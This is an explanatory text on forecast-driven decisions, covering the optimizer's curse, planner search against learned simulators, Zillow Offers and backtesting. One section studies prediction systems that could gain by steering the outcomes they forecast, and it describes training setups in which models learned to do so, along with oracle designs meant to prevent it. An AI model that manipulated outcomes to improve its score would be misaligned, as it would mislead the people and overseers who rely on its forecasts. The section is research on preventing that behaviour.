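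The main obstacle is data, because a patient's record, like the heater shop's, doesn't show what would have happened under a different decision. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that estimating benefit requires either large, detailed randomised trials or records of every important factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. The Wisconsin study shows how large the samples must be. With 1,888 pupils, its estimate of the high-risk label's effect was uncertain by about 6.8 points either way. Reducing that to one point would take about 46 times as many pupils near the line, or about 87,000, which is more than a year group in the state. Separate estimates for different kinds of pupil would require even more.

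Where such data don't exist, Wang and colleagues suggest using simple public categories or a partial lottery, which selects at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They warn that a lottery may be unsuitable for decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters most. A school that used a lottery to fill scarce tutoring places could also learn who benefits from tutoring, by comparing the pupils who got a place with the similar group who didn't.

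## Why the plan with the best forecast disappoints

A hospital choosing among treatments, or a retailer choosing among stocking plans, will usually pick the option with the highest estimated benefit or profit. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, because a favourable error helps an option reach the top. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It can occur even when the forecasts have no effect on demand.

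### Ten equally good plans

Suppose a retailer compares ten stocking plans, each of which would earn a profit of 100. The errors in its forecasts are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The largest of ten such errors is 15.4 on average, so a retailer that picks the plan with the highest forecast will expect a profit of about 115, on average, and earn 100.

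*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as σ × m_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. m_N is 1.54 for ten plans, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. Comparing more plans therefore increases the overestimate, but slowly.

The overestimate is smaller when the plans' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three plans. The table rescales the figures to forecast errors with a standard deviation of 10.

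| Gap in true value between one plan and the next | Chance of choosing the best plan | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 92% | 2.1 |
| 30 | 98% | 0.7 |

Their original paper had put the overestimate for a gap of 10 at only 2.2, because of a mistake in the simulation.

With a gap of 20, the retailer nearly always chooses the right plan but still expects too much from it. The curse does more harm when the retailer compares the winner with an option whose value it already knows. If its current plan reliably earns 100 and switching costs 10, the retailer will act on a forecast of 115 and pay for a change that brings no gain.

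Retraining corrects only some of the errors. Suppose using a plan for one week shows what it is really worth. In a typical case, the five highest forecasts for the ten plans are about 115, 110, 107, 104 and 101. The retailer tries these five plans in turn, is disappointed each time, and then stops because the remaining forecasts are all below 100. It never discovers that it underestimated the other five plans, even if one of them is the best.

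### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, is to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of what such plans are usually worth. The retailer then ranks the plans by the combined figures. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

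Here τ is the spread of true values among such plans, and σ is again the standard deviation of the error. A noisier estimate has a smaller w, so it moves further towards the prior mean. For example, suppose such plans earn 100 on average, with τ = 10.

| Plan | Estimate | σ | w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested new warehouse layout | 120 | 20 | 0.2 | 104 |
| Small change to the current layout | 112 | 5 | 0.8 | 109.6 |

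The correction reverses the ranking. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the winning plan's adjusted estimate is right on average, no matter how many plans the retailer compares.

If the prior is too wide, some of the bias remains. Suppose the retailer compares ten plans with σ = 10 and assumes τ = 20 when it is really 5. The winning estimate will be about 17 above the prior mean on average. The correct prior would reduce that to about 3, but the retailer's prior reduces it only to about 14. A prior that is too narrow shrinks estimates too much and can hide an exceptional plan. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta, 2025) warns that the choice of prior matters especially when the same data both select a winner and measure it, and proposes adjusting the amount of shrinkage for each online experiment.

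### Errors that fresh data do not remove

Shrinkage also fails if the errors don't average out to zero. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this with an example that can be adapted to lorries. Suppose the profit from a lorry rises steadily with its load, reaching $100 at 99% of the legal limit, then falls steeply to zero at 100% because inspectors turn the lorry back. The planner has unlimited records of lorries with random loads and fits a straight line that starts at zero.

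The line is a good forecast for almost every load, with a typical error of about $6. But it peaks at a load of 100%, where it predicts $99.50 and the lorry actually earns nothing. A second model trained on separate records would have the same flaw, so it would confirm the forecast.

Bastani and colleagues then simulated a real planning problem, choosing where to settle refugees so that more of them find work. They generated records of 33,000 past refugees in 43 locations so that no assignment could raise expected employment. They then used a model trained on these records to choose locations for 1,000 new arrivals. The type of model used in a well-known earlier proposal forecast about 60% more employment, although the true gain was zero. Two other types overestimated the gain by less. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

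The simulation doesn't show that those programmes fail. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, researchers behind one programme found gains with a method that doesn't use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. But judging a plan by a model's forecasts is common. In a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions, 53 did this, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the plan.

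### Searching a learned simulator

A learned simulator is a model trained on past records to predict the result of any action. A planner can use it to evaluate thousands of plans without carrying them out. For example, the heater retailer's simulator might learn, from weeks with 100 to 140 heaters in stock, that each extra heater in stock adds 0.3 sales. If a sale earns $40 and stocking an extra heater costs $5, the simulator predicts a gain of $7 from every extra heater, at any stock level. A planner that searches all levels will fill the warehouse, even if it holds 2,000 heaters and the town has far too few buyers for them.

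The curse is worse in such a search than it was with the ten plans, because the errors are largest where the simulator has no data. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 equally good plans. The forecasts have a standard error of 10 for 9,000 of them and 50 for the 1,000 furthest from past experience. The best-looking of those 1,000 will seem about 160 units better than it is, so the planner will almost always choose it.

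Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how well a planner's plans work as its search continues. In one task, a simulated agent has to get through a door into another room. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the simulator predicts will end closest to the goal, samples again around those, and repeats. On 148 problems, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round.

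| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 (the standard setting) | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Meanwhile, the simulator's predictions kept improving. After 30 rounds, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved in at least one round. The predicted distance from the goal barely distinguished these failures from successes (AUC 0.51). Limiting each action to the range in the training data raised success to 52%, but didn't help on a robot-arm task, where the bad plans mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences that the simulator mispredicted.

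Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of simulator, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. In the door task, one of the worst cases, some training images were labeled with the wrong positions, and the search found plans that depended on those errors. Each plan also ran to the end without revision, whereas a planner that revises its orders every week has more chances to recover.

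To fix this, Tian and colleagues use a small network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted states. The planner then penalises any plan whose actions don't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the door task from 39% to 76%, with little extra computing.

More search can also help. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether failed planners had overlooked a solution that their simulator would have rated above the chosen plan. In a block-pushing task, most failed planners had, and a search four times larger brought the real outcomes closer to the goal. In another set of tasks, the simulator's forecasts ranked plans little better than chance. Copying the average of similar past demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks in that set, compared with at most 87 when the simulator chose among the demonstrations.

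Accuracy on past data doesn't show which kind of task a planner faces. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied models that score plans after learning from labelled comparisons. One model predicted 88% of the held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the plans' true value. A retailer therefore has to validate an inventory simulator on the orders its planner would choose.

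Retraining a simulator on failed plans can correct its errors. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulator predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grip had missed. The experimenters carried out the planner's plans, added the failures to the training data, and retrained both the simulator and the planner. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 84.8% in the setting that improved most. A retailer that collected failures this way might be left with a warehouse full of unsold heaters each time.

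### Pessimistic planning

A pessimistic planner marks down plans whose results it can't predict well. The strictest version considers a set M of models that all fit the records and chooses the plan π with the best worst case:

max over π of [min over m in M of J(π, m)],

where J(π, m) is what the plan would earn if model m were true. A milder version subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward r for each action a in each situation s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form as

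r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a).

The uncertainty is u, and λ sets how cautious the planner is. A common way to estimate u is to train several models on the same records and measure how much their predictions disagree.

Suppose five models forecast the profit from two plans. Plan A is close to past practice, and its forecasts are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Plan B is unlike anything the retailer has tried, and its forecasts are 60, 100, 120, 140 and 180, with a standard deviation of 40.

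| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100 | 120 | B |
| Average minus penalty, λ = 1 | 98.6 | 80 | A |
| Best worst case | 98 | 60 | A |

The choice changes from B to A when λ passes about 0.52.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why this helps. When a planner uses raw estimates, one large error on any plan can make it choose a bad plan. If the penalties are at least as large as the errors, a pessimistic planner's choice falls short of the best plan by at most twice the best plan's penalty. It can therefore do well with records that cover the best plan and few others. But disagreement between models doesn't reveal an error they share. Five straight lines fitted to the lorry records would all predict a high profit at 100% of the legal limit, so the penalty there would be close to zero.

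### What too much caution costs

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, varied the penalty in 12 tasks in which simulated robots learn how to move from fixed records. The average score, where 100 is roughly expert performance, was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with λ = 0.2, 73.1 with λ = 1 and 57.4 with λ = 5. The effect differed between tasks, and in one a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

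This is evidence against heavy penalties more than against caution itself. Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for a planner without a penalty, and that planner still ended a simulated run when its models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the records. The best rival method was explicitly pessimistic and averaged 83.6.

In a simpler example from the same paper, an agent can choose between two options but has records of only one, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chooses the familiar option, even if the other is much better. Without the penalty, it tries the unfamiliar option briefly and keeps it only if it proves rewarding. A pessimistic salad shop would likewise have no reason to place the larger orders that reveal missing demand. A retailer could be pessimistic in its routine orders and still set aside a small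 budget for trials.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs a US property website and publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. Its Zillow Offers service also bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. This business had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, according to the company's letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire.

Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Neither figure measures how well Zillow could forecast a resale price months later. Zillow aimed to keep its average result per home within two percentage points of breaking even. On an earnings call, Zillow (2021) reported a gain of 5.76% for the second quarter and forecast a loss of 5% to 7% for the fourth. On a $400,000 home, those percentages equal a gain of about $23,000 and a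 loss of $20,000 to $28,000.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In October it paused new offers and blamed a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The Real Deal (2022) put the final loss on the business at $880 million and the average loss per home sold at about $25,000 before interest.

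Of the four possible explanations for the overpayment, market change has the best support. Zillow's forecasts were too low and then too high within a few months, whereas buying overvalued homes would only have made results worse than forecast. The company blamed the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then an unprecedented rise in prices. It had an interest in blaming the market, but the swing in its results fits that account. Zillow also reported limited capacity for renovation and resale, which delayed some sales and so exposed it to price changes for longer.

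The optimizer's curse would apply because owners accept high offers more readily than low ones. Suppose two companies value a home with independent errors of 5%, and the owner takes the higher offer. The winner will have overvalued the home by 2.8% on average. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Zillow very likely experienced some selection of this kind, but the write-down doesn't measure it. Measuring it would require comparing the homes whose owners accepted Zillow's offers with those whose owners refused.

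Sellers may also know things about a home that aren't in the software's data. Suppose five homes look identical in that data but are worth $360,000, $380,000, $400,000, $420,000 and $440,000, and only the owners know which is which. If the company offers $400,000, it gets the three cheapest, worth $380,000 on average, and loses an average of $20,000 per home. If it offers $380,000, it gets the two cheapest and still loses an average of $10,000 per home. The business can work only if owners will accept less than their homes are worth in exchange for a quick sale. If each would accept $20,000 less, an offer of $380,000 gets the three cheapest homes and the company breaks even, before costs.

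Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) built a much fuller model of this trade-off in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* They found that companies like Zillow Offers mostly bought homes that were easy to value. One of them writes in a Columbia Business School article that a valuation error just above 5% can attract enough problem homes to make such a company's market share collapse. This is good evidence that sellers' knowledge threatens the business model. But the data covered 2013 to 2018, according to Stanford GSB, so they can't show how much sellers' knowledge contributed to the 2021 losses.

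Zillow could also have affected prices without meaning to. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) found evidence that buyers rely on the Zestimate. If they do, sale prices move towards the estimate, so it looks more accurate than it is and its errors enter the data used for later estimates. This is evidence of a feedback loop through the website, but it doesn't connect the loop to the write-down. Zillow's own purchases were probably too few to move national prices. Americans bought about 6.9 million homes in 2021, so the 9,680 that Zillow bought in one quarter were roughly 0.6% of a quarter's sales. The share would have been higher in the few dozen markets where Zillow Offers operated, and prices there could have responded.

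## Predictors that gain by steering the outcome

Zillow's published estimates may influence the prices they forecast even if the software does not select estimates for that effect. But when a company rewards a forecasting system only for accuracy, the system's error can fall either because the forecast improves or because the outcome moves closer to the forecast. It is disputed whether such a system would learn to steer outcomes to reduce its error.

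### What a scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and what then happened. It is proper if forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Squared error is the standard example. If the forecast is p and the event's true probability is q, the expected squared error is

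q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is, and it is zero only when p = q. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it is largest when q is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecast has no effect on q, the forecaster can't change the second term, so an honest forecast gets the best score. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out that a 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumed that the forecast has no such effect, and that most work since has relied on the same assumption.

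A forecast that changes q, the probability of the event, can lower q(1 − q), the expected squared error that remains even when the forecast equals q. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will fail, and depositors react. If it publishes 0.5, the bank fails with probability 0.5, and if it publishes 0.9, the bank fails with probability 0.9. Both forecasts match the true probability, but the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. A forecaster paid for accuracy would earn more by publishing 0.9, which makes the failure more likely. A self-confirming forecast of 0.1 would score just as well, because the expected error falls as either outcome becomes more certain.

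### When the best-scoring forecast is wrong

The forecaster may do even better with a forecast that doesn't match the resulting probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a forecast of p makes the chance of a bank run p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning that the chance of a run matches the forecast once people have read it, but none of them has the lowest expected error.

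| Forecast | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets the best score by predicting that a run is certain. This overstates the probability of a run by about five percentage points, but the forecast also makes a run so likely that little uncertainty remains to lower the score.

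Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is in some cases not self-consistent, even where only one self-consistent forecast exists and people respond weakly. They also prove that under fairly mild conditions, if the response is drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, excluding forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

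Limiting how much a forecast can influence an event also limits how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. Suppose a forecast of a yes-or-no event is scored by squared error, and raising it by one point changes the true probability by at most α points. The best-scoring forecast then differs from the resulting probability by at most α times its own distance from 50%. In the earlier biased-coin example, α was 0.3 and the best-scoring forecast was 75%, so the limit was 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points. The error was exactly that large, since the event happened 67.5% of the time. With α = 0.1, the error can't exceed 5 points, because no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%.

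The errors remain noticeable with more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 948 random ways for the probabilities of five outcomes to respond to a forecast. On average, the best-scoring forecast was as far from the true probabilities as one that shifts about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

For events with only two outcomes, and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a rule can be designed to keep this error as small as the designer likes. However, the rule must treat the same mistake very differently at different probabilities. To keep the error below about 0.7 points when α is 0.5, the rule penalises a small misreport roughly 360 times as heavily at a probability of two thirds as at one half. The forecaster would still have a reason to choose one self-consistent forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily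 small.

### Audits and rival forecasters

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an auditor who may catch a dishonest forecaster. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance, and publishing a forecast moves that chance halfway towards the forecast. The forecaster's score is based on squared error, minus an expected fine of c times the square of the forecast's distance from 0.7. The forecaster scores best by reporting 0.8 when c = 1 and 0.71 when c = 10.

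No fine brings the forecast down to exactly 0.7. When the exaggeration is very small, the expected fine grows with its square while the gain grows in direct proportion to it, so the predictor gains by exaggerating a little unless the event is already certain or exactly as likely as not.

Chan proposes paying the predictor a flat fee whatever happens and relying entirely on the audit. This needs an auditor who can find out what the probability would have been without the forecast, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine a piece of software. The scheme also treats the probability before publication as the honest answer, which may be badly wrong after publication. In another version of the model, confident forecasts make people complacent, and publishing an "honest" forecast of 0.9 lowers the event's probability to 0.64.

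*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) covers a case closer to planning, in which a decision-maker asks what would happen under each available action and then picks one. Even if the forecasts affect the outcome only through that choice, the forecaster can gain by influencing it. Suppose plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict.

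Hudson proposes hiring two forecasters and paying each the difference between its own score and its rival's. Moving the retailer to the more predictable plan would raise both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. Each can profit only by being more accurate than the other about the plan the retailer chooses. Hudson proves that the retailer then gets its preferred plan and an honest forecast for it, without having to tell the forecasters what it values.

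The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and that each responds optimally to the other. Two models trained on the same sales records would share many errors, and competition wouldn't expose those. In small experiments, though, models trained in competition didn't learn to manipulate the choice. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more fully than just taking away the reward for it did.

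A more direct approach is to score only the first term of the formula for squared error, (p − q)², and leave out the event's uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the scorer has an unbiased estimate of that term. For a yes-or-no event, such an estimate needs two independent outcomes under the same forecast. If the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, each 1 or 0, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − q)². The bank forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 would then score equally well. But the bank can fail only once, so nobody could calculate this score for it. A retailer with many similar products might be able to approximate the score, as long as one product's sales didn't affect another's.

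### Two tests of what training rewards

So far we have assumed that the forecaster accounts for its own influence and uses it, but a trained model might do neither. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a model to exploit its influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's data that the system causes. They call an incentive hidden if a model could gain by acting on it but the training method wouldn't teach the model to act on it.

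Their tests are deliberately simple, so that a model will almost certainly take the gain if its training rewards it.

- **Forecasting.** In each round, the model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the right forecast for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A model that does this accepts a larger error now for a smaller one later.
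- **Choosing.** In each round, the model cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the previous round. Defecting earns an extra half point at once but costs a full point in the next round. The designers want a model that considers only the current reward, so it should defect.

Ordinary training passed both tests. It adjusts the model to reduce error on the data just observed, and a forecast above 0.5 only increases that error. The benefit of such a forecast comes a round later, and the calculation doesn't link it to the forecast that caused it.

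Population-based training often failed. This method trains many copies of a model side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. If one model happens to forecast above 0.5, its next task is easier, its error falls, and the method copies it. Selection between models has the same effect as planning ahead, even though no individual model has learned to do so. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

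This failure can occur without an extra layer of selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, failed the choosing test in three of five runs, even when set to ignore future rewards. A model that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its current reward, and Q-learning wrongly attributes that higher reward to the current action.

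Krueger and colleagues then tried context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every round. A model that makes the next round easier no longer benefits, because another model has taken its place. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where models still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

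Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service. There, showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among models more than 60% accurate, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

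The results probably differ from those of the simple tests because changes in the news service accumulate over hundreds of rounds, whereas an action in the tests makes one later round easier in one place. Every copy of the service also tends to drift towards a narrower audience, so a model moved to another copy may serve an audience that competing models have already made easier to predict.

### Able to profit, or trying to

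A model that could gain by steering the outcome does not necessarily learn to do so. There is reason to think most planners don't, because ordinary training ignores the model's effect on the data. This is also why retraining led away from the optimum in the biased-coin example. Hardt adds that, with a strong enough penalty on large forecasts, the result of retraining eventually stops depending on the starting model, even if conditions keep changing. If the response is linear, a model that happened to steer at the start would therefore lose that advantage over time.

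Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about several common methods, including repeated retraining and prediction markets made up of many small traders. These methods lead to forecasts that are self-consistent, or nearly so, without favouring those with less uncertainty. But where several self-consistent forecasts exist, the starting point can determine which one the system reaches, so a newspaper could still arrive at the 0.9 forecast for the bank by accident.

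Hudson lists ways a predictor might still come to steer the outcome. A model might search through possible forecasts and choose the one it expects to score best. A process other than ordinary training, such as population-based training or competition between companies, might select between models. Or a model trained only on historical data might learn a general habit of seeking good scores, and act on it once its forecasts begin to affect people.

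Selection between models seems the most relevant to a company today. Suppose a retailer runs two versions of its planner in similar towns and keeps whichever has the lower forecast error. If one version's orders happen to make sales more regular, and so easier to forecast, the retailer will keep it for that reason, even though neither version was trained to steer sales. The retailer has in effect added the same layer of selection that made population-based training fail. One such choice would have a small effect, but a company may make hundreds of them.

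No published study shows that a deployed planner has learned to steer outcomes in order to improve its accuracy. The evidence that training can produce this behaviour comes from simulations built to make it possible. These simulations suggest that the choice of training method matters, but they don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

Rising accuracy alone would not show that a predictor has learned anything. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, a 2026 study, 201 people chose five times between taking one box and taking two, and saw an AI's prediction after each round. When the AI always predicted that they would take two, more of them came to do so, so its accuracy rose even though its prediction never changed.

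The owner of a planner rewarded for sales or profit wants it to influence customers. Amazon's patent, for example, proposed discounts on parcels already nearby. With a planner rewarded for accuracy, the concern is that its owner may believe it only observes customers.

### How much a firm could gain by steering

Whatever a planner's training rewards, it can't gain much from steering if people barely respond to it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can move people. If F is the set of actions open to the firm, its performative power is

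P = the maximum, over actions f in F, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is the data about person u as things stand, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, E is the expected value, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between z(u) and z_f(u). For a map service, the distance could be 1 if a driver changes roads and 0 otherwise. If the most influential message the service could send would make 300 of 1,000 drivers change roads, its power is 0.3.

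An investigator doesn't have to find that message, because any message that moves 120 drivers proves that the power is at least 0.12. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that investigators can use the measure in advance, to assess whether a platform could cause a particular change, or afterwards, to measure the effect of what it did. They don't need to know the firm's motives or define its market.

The measure also limits the gain from steering. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, the score is squared error, and no model the firm could use would change more than 1% of outcomes. Changing one outcome changes its squared error by at most 1, so a model's average error on the data it would create is within 0.01 of its average error on today's data. The model that best fits today's data is therefore within 0.02 of the lowest error any model could achieve by steering. If a model could change half of all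 outcomes, this bound would be useless.

Hardt and colleagues find that in a simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each person differently. Competition reduces this power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none, though real services are seldom perfect substitutes. To estimate a platform's power in practice, Hardt and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of an item's position on a page. If moving a product to the top slot raises its clicks, the platform's power is at least as large as that effect.

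### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another way to remove the incentive is to score a forecaster only when its forecast can't have had any effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With a small probability, software hides the answer from everyone.
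3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle.
4. If people do read the answer, the oracle gets no score.

Since nobody reads the scored answers, the guarantee of a proper scoring rule applies again, and the oracle scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may not be what its users need. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company due to earn 10 would earn 13 after a forecast of 10, while the self-consistent forecast, the one that would come true after being read, was 17.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were hidden but not on those that people read. Under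 this rule, even a perfect counterfactual forecast is typically off by about 4.4 when people read it, compared with an average unread profit of 12.5.

Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. A retailer that made one forecast a week and hid 1% of them would get a scored answer about once every two years. When a forecast was hidden, the retailer would have to order without it. It also couldn't use a second oracle's forecast, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. In a hospital, a patient could die because a warning was hidden.

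The design works best for warnings, where the user wants to know what will happen if nobody acts so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the answer is hidden only inside the system's model of the world. Users can still see every real answer, but the model must be accurate about a situation that may never have occurred.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. People read the answer it gives, so the oracle could still gain by naming an outcome that its answer makes more likely. It is therefore best used only for questions whose right answer doesn't change once everyone knows it.

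### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The most developed recent proposal tries to prevent the incentive from arising during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability of statements given a fixed set of data. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because its training gives it no incentive to bring about one outcome rather than another through its predictions.

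Training must not reward or select a version of the predictor for the consequences of using it. This rules out choosing between versions by their error after deployment, as the retailer with two planners did. Later outcomes can still enter the training data for a future round as ordinary records. The predictor can also forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as those effects never determine which version is kept.

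Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. To find R, group the possible predictors by training error before training begins; R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They have not measured either number for a real system, and they list requirements for preparing the data but do not provide a finished algorithm.

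The guarantee also doesn't cover most planners. It applies to the predictor but not to software that acts on the predictions, and it excludes harm from ordinary prediction errors. A planner could still order too few heaters every week, even if its forecaster gains nothing by influencing the outcome.

If several forecasts would each come true once announced, separate software chooses between them by written rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom in that choice. Heitzig also rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because anyone who has read it is no longer in the situation it describes.

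Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has no choice about what to report. In one example, a forecast of a start-up's success would be self-confirming at 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, and the chance of success is 0.4 if nobody hears a forecast. The smallest set that meets Heitzig's conditions includes 0.1 but neither of the higher values, because repeatedly updating from 0.4 leads down to 0.1. A more even-handed version gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. That range shows how much depends on the announcement, but it would be little help to an investor, and a warehouse given a similar range would still need somebody to choose how many heaters to order.

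## How to test a planner that changes its own data

The usual first test of a new stock planner is a backtest, which replays past records to estimate what the planner would have earned. For each past week, the software runs the planner to get an order, adds the goods that arrive, subtracts the sales and works out the profit. This costs little money and puts no real stock at risk, but it assumes that customers would have wanted the same goods whatever the planner had ordered.

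A backtest would give a wrong result for the heater retailer whose full shelves attracted buyers. The retailer held 140 heaters and sold 112 a week. A backtest of a planner that held only 112 would replay the recorded demand of 112 and predict no lost sales. But weekly demand was 70 + 0.3 × stock, so demand would fall to about 104 and the retailer would lose about eight sales a week.

### What Amazon's backtest assumes

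Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained and tested a learned planner on Amazon's records. They assumed that the planner's orders don't affect a product's demand, selling price, purchase cost or lead time. For prices, they justified this by noting that a retailer that matches its competitors' prices doesn't set its own freely. Under this assumption, only the stock level depends on the planner, and it can be calculated from orders, arrivals and sales. The same historical record can therefore be used to test any ordering rule.

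Sales records miss demand when a product is out of stock, so Madeka and colleagues estimate it from page views:

estimated demand = sales while in stock + conversion rate × page views while out of stock.

If 5% of visitors normally buy a product and 400 people view its page while it is out of stock, the backtest adds 20 sales. The estimate will be too low if the website shows unavailable products to fewer people.

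They also prove a limit on the backtest's error. Let J(θ) be the true expected profit per product under ordering rule θ, and Ĵ(θ) the backtest's estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in a list of K candidates satisfies

|J(θ) − Ĵ(θ)| ≤ T(R_max − R_min) × (ε + √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)).

Here T is the number of weeks, N is the number of products, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest profits a product can make in a week. The term ε is the average error in the estimates that fill gaps in the records, such as demand during a stockout.

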